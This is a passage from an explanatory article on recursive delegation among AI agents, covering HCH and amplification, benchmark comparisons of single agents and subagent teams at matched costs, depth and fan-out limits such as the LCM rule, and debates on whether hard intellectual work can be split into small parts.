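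In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), Lumer and Paul replaced the plain model calls with full coding agents, which can use files, run code and plan. A parent agent writes a script that starts many of these agents in parallel. With GPT-5 as the model throughout, this design raised the score of OpenAI's coding agent Codex on a version of OOLONG from 71.75% to 81.36%.

### Recursion compared with a single context

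An agent with a full context window can summarise its work, discard the original text and continue. Yang and colleagues proved that, in theory, no method that keeps all its work in one context can do better than this. Summarising and constant-depth recursion have the same limit, which is PSPACE if the context has polynomial length. Exceeding that limit requires recursion whose depth grows with the size of the problem.

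The gains from one level of delegation on OOLONG-Pairs are consistent with this, because the theorem assumes a summary that keeps everything later steps will need, and real models don't write such summaries. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an agent that repeatedly summarised its text scored 0.1 on that task.

Theorists have also studied agents that exchange messages without forming a tree. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) proves essentially matching upper and lower bounds on the resources such systems need. The proofs assume that the number of layers in each model stays fixed as the input grows.

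### Models trained to delegate

Yang and colleagues also trained models to delegate. One task was to decide whether a logical formula has a solution. The model sets one variable and calls itself on the remaining formula. If that fails, it tries the variable's other value. A model with three billion parameters solved 98% of easy problems, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, although its training included no hard ones. Much larger models without special training scored about 50% on the hard problems, the same as guessing.

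A more even comparison used Go on a four-by-four board. Three small networks of the same size trained for the same number of steps on the same solver's searches. On positions that needed longer searches than those in training, the recursive network reproduced the whole search 38.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a network that wrote everything in one context and 5.6% for one that could erase and summarise. On positions like those in training, all three named the right winner at least 96% of the time, so recursion mattered much less when only the final answer counted.

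The deepest trees come from Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, who trained a single model to act at every level. In training, each agent's reward is

s + λ × (average success of its direct helpers),

where s is its own success, between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.4, an agent that completes its task while half its helpers succeed gets 1.2. The formula uses the average, so an agent can't earn more just by calling more helpers. Because deep levels contain many more agents than the root level, the researchers also gave every level the same total weight in training.

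One of their tests was a crafting game in which an item may need ingredients that the agent has to craft first. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on items with four to six layers of ingredients and a depth limit of six, then tested it on items with up to nine layers and a limit of twelve. The agents delegated up to ten levels deep and solved much harder tasks than those in training. Across their experiments, running independent parts in parallel made the agents up to 2.5 times faster than agents that worked alone.

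Gandhi and colleagues note that benefits from more than one level of delegation had been hard to find before. Success is easier in their game because recipes specify exactly how to split each task, and a program can check whether a helper made the right item. The logic and Go experiments, the 2018 amplification experiments and the million-step puzzle also supplied the method of splitting, so none of this work required agents to discover how to divide an unfamiliar problem.

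### Single agents and teams at matched budgets

A team may outperform one agent simply because it uses more computing power. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) therefore compares using a fixed computing budget for a single stronger agent with sharing it among many. Which works better depends partly on how quickly one agent improves with more computing time.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models. In the teams closest to a delegation tree, a coordinator directed several agents one level below it. To match budgets, the researchers gave a single agent more rounds of work than each team member.

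On financial analysis, the coordinated teams scored 63.1% on average and single agents 34.9%. One agent could look up regulatory filings while others searched the news. On planning tasks in a Minecraft-like world, the teams scored 28.2% and single agents 56.8%. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stones and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and messages between the agents used up much of the budget.

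On the other four sets of tasks, coordinated teams had small gains or losses, apart from a 19% relative drop on command-line work. Teams tended to help less when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks.

Agents that worked independently, with nobody comparing their answers, did worst on planning, at 17.0%. Kim and colleagues estimate from the transcripts that such teams amplified errors 17.2 times and coordinated teams 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

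*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that this study matched budgets only loosely. Both kinds of system averaged about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but the study describes no limit on individual runs. Coordinated teams averaged 27.7 turns and single agents 7.2. The 2026 paper caps each run's budget, counting hidden reasoning and messages between agents.

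A team's efficiency can depend on whether token use is measured per agent or in total. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents, but total use kept rising as teams grew larger.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, measured results against the actual cost of each run. A coding agent had to build a whole program or software library, either alone or with up to 20 subagents at once, one level below it. Hidden tests then checked the result. NL2Repo supplies only a written specification, while ProgramBench also lets agents run the original program and compare outputs. On 30 randomly chosen tasks from each, the average results were:

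| Model and tasks | One agent | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% for $3.02 | 70.6% for $11.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% for $5.69 | 77.4% for $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% for $1.77 | 71.0% for $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% for $5.50 | 84.2% for $14.30 |

One agent did as well as the team or better at equal cost. The gains are also uncertain, because two runs of the same system on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from one task.

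Subagents helped more on hard ProgramBench tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they added 8.8 points and nearly quadrupled the cost. But much of this gain came from extra checking. When the researchers told a single agent, in effect, to try all the original program's functions before starting, it gained 6.7 points and cost 50% more. GPT-6.1 Sol already checked its work for longer, and subagents added only 2.8 points.

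Lyu and colleagues kept agents working for many hours on three hard tasks. At equal cost, the team finished clearly ahead of the single agent on one task, slightly ahead on another and behind on the third. The researchers then compared three ways to continue a single agent's unfinished code: an agent that kept the old conversation, which the software condensed automatically; an agent whose conversation they cleared every three hours; and a new team. The agent with the cleared conversation made faster progress in the first hour than the one that kept the old conversation. Their final scores were close in five of six comparisons, and the agent with the cleared conversation finished clearly ahead in the sixth. At equal cost, the new team did no better than the agent with the cleared conversation. Some of the benefit of delegation in these runs may therefore come from starting with an empty context,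 which a single agent can also do.

### How systems stop endless delegation

Systems usually prevent endless delegation with a fixed depth limit. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a recursive call at the limit becomes an ordinary model call, so the agent still gets an answer. Gandhi and colleagues also limit the number of steps each agent can take.

A depth limit doesn't restrict fan-out. Zhang and colleagues added a warning to Qwen3-Coder's instructions because the model otherwise made thousands of calls for simple tasks. Codex allows subagents only with the user's permission. *Spine* (2026) observes that when agents mark out subtasks by calling other agents, splitting the work more finely requires more agents and messages. It therefore recommends recording each subtask's start and end separately from the decision to delegate it.

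*LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes Lossless Context Management, a system that restricts delegation with a rule instead of a fixed depth limit. Before a subagent can delegate, it must state which part of the task it is handing over and which part it will do itself. If it keeps nothing, the system rejects the call and tells the subagent to do the work directly. Each delegated task must therefore be smaller than the task it came from.

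The rule doesn't apply to three kinds of delegation:

- The root agent can delegate its whole task, because no agent above it has delegated to it.
- Agents that can only read files don't need the rule, because they can't start further agents.
- An agent can split its work into parallel tasks without keeping any of it.

Ehrlich and Blackman argue that delegation must eventually stop because the task shrinks at every level, and saw no runaway delegation in their tests. But this guarantees an end only if the task can't keep shrinking forever. An agent might keep a trivial part, such as checking the spelling, and pass on the rest, and its helper might do the same. The system also relies on each agent's own description of what it is keeping. A budget of calls that shrinks with every delegation, as in some versions of HCH, would stop the delegation even if the agents described their work badly.

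Their coding agent scored 74.8 on OOLONG, compared with 70.3 for Anthropic's Claude Code using the same models. They attribute the advantage mainly to a tool that processes each list item in a separate call, not to the rule about delegation.

The number of agents in a large run is a poor guide to its depth. Lyu and colleagues cite a project in which 16 Claude agents worked in parallel to write a 100,000-line compiler. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. One coordinator could direct 10,000 agents at a depth of one, while a tree with a fan-out of ten would need four levels. These figures alone don't show which arrangement OpenAI used.

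### Whether intellectual work splits into small pieces

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether short-lived agents could do work that normally requires one person to study a subject for a long time. A group of people who each work for 15 minutes and never learn physics may not be equivalent to a physicist. They could in principle carry out the steps of some program that does physics, but we could then infer little about what the program does from their good intentions.

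The coding experiments provide some evidence that a long task can still succeed when the worker changes partway through. An agent that started afresh every three hours, with only the code and notes from earlier sessions, usually ended up scoring about as well as one that continued its old conversation. However, a fast model does far more work in three hours than a person does in 15 minutes, and each new session used a model that already knew how to program. Iterated amplification also differs from HCH here, because the model keeps what it learns in training from one round to the next.

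Other critics compare HCH to a large bureaucracy, where they think the main difficulty is dividing a problem into parts that fit back together. Copies of one careful person would share the same values, which should prevent failures caused by employees pursuing their own interests, but the critics reply that most people in bureaucracies already mean well. Even when a manager explains a whole project without dividing it, the staff may misunderstand its purpose and solve the wrong problem. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) expect a similar problem in long chains of AI agents. If every agent simply complies with requests, small misunderstandings pass all the way down the chain, so they want agents to question ambiguous requests.

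Several measurements support the critics' point about dividing problems. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 long problems made of linked subproblems. The model alone solved 38.7%, the recursive version solved 50.6%, and the recursive version with hints about how to split the problems solved 65.6%. In mathematics, the model alone scored 26.0%, delegation without hints lowered the score to 5.6%, and delegation with hints raised it to 32.0%. The model often failed to divide the problems well by itself, even though they were built from parts.

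Combining the parts also takes work. The hidden tests for NL2Repo check each module of a library separately. After five minutes, teams passed 47.2% of them, compared with 16.9% for single agents. ProgramBench tests the whole program, so no test passes until an agent has connected the modules, and teams had no early lead on it.

Defenders of HCH reply that these difficulties make it inefficient but don't prevent it from finding good answers. It could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking. The root could pass the unchanged question to several teams, which would try different approaches and criticise one another's work, and pointers to the original question would help agents clear up misunderstandings. Once a model has learned to imitate the tree, the extra checking might increase the human work only by a constant factor. No experiment described here devoted close to that share of its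 effort to checking, so the poor results of small teams don't refute this reply. But those results do weaken it for systems that have to compete with a single agent using the same resources.

The critics answer that some judgments can't be delegated. A person who can't tell an expert from a convincing fraud probably can't tell which adviser can, either. And if the whole tree overlooks an important question, a person who hasn't thought of it can't detect the omission from the tree's answer. Defenders accept that nobody can list every necessary precaution in advance, but they expect a carefully chosen team to work out the missing ones with HCH's help. The benchmarks can't settle this disagreement, because they include only tasks that the researchers already know how to score.

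Ought acknowledges that, in its own design, every worker may act sensibly on what they can see while the tree as a whole goes wrong. It suggests giving workers a record of the entire tree and letting them delegate the work of examining it. But a large tree is too complex for any one worker to understand, so examining it piece by piece may require the same ability that the workers lack.
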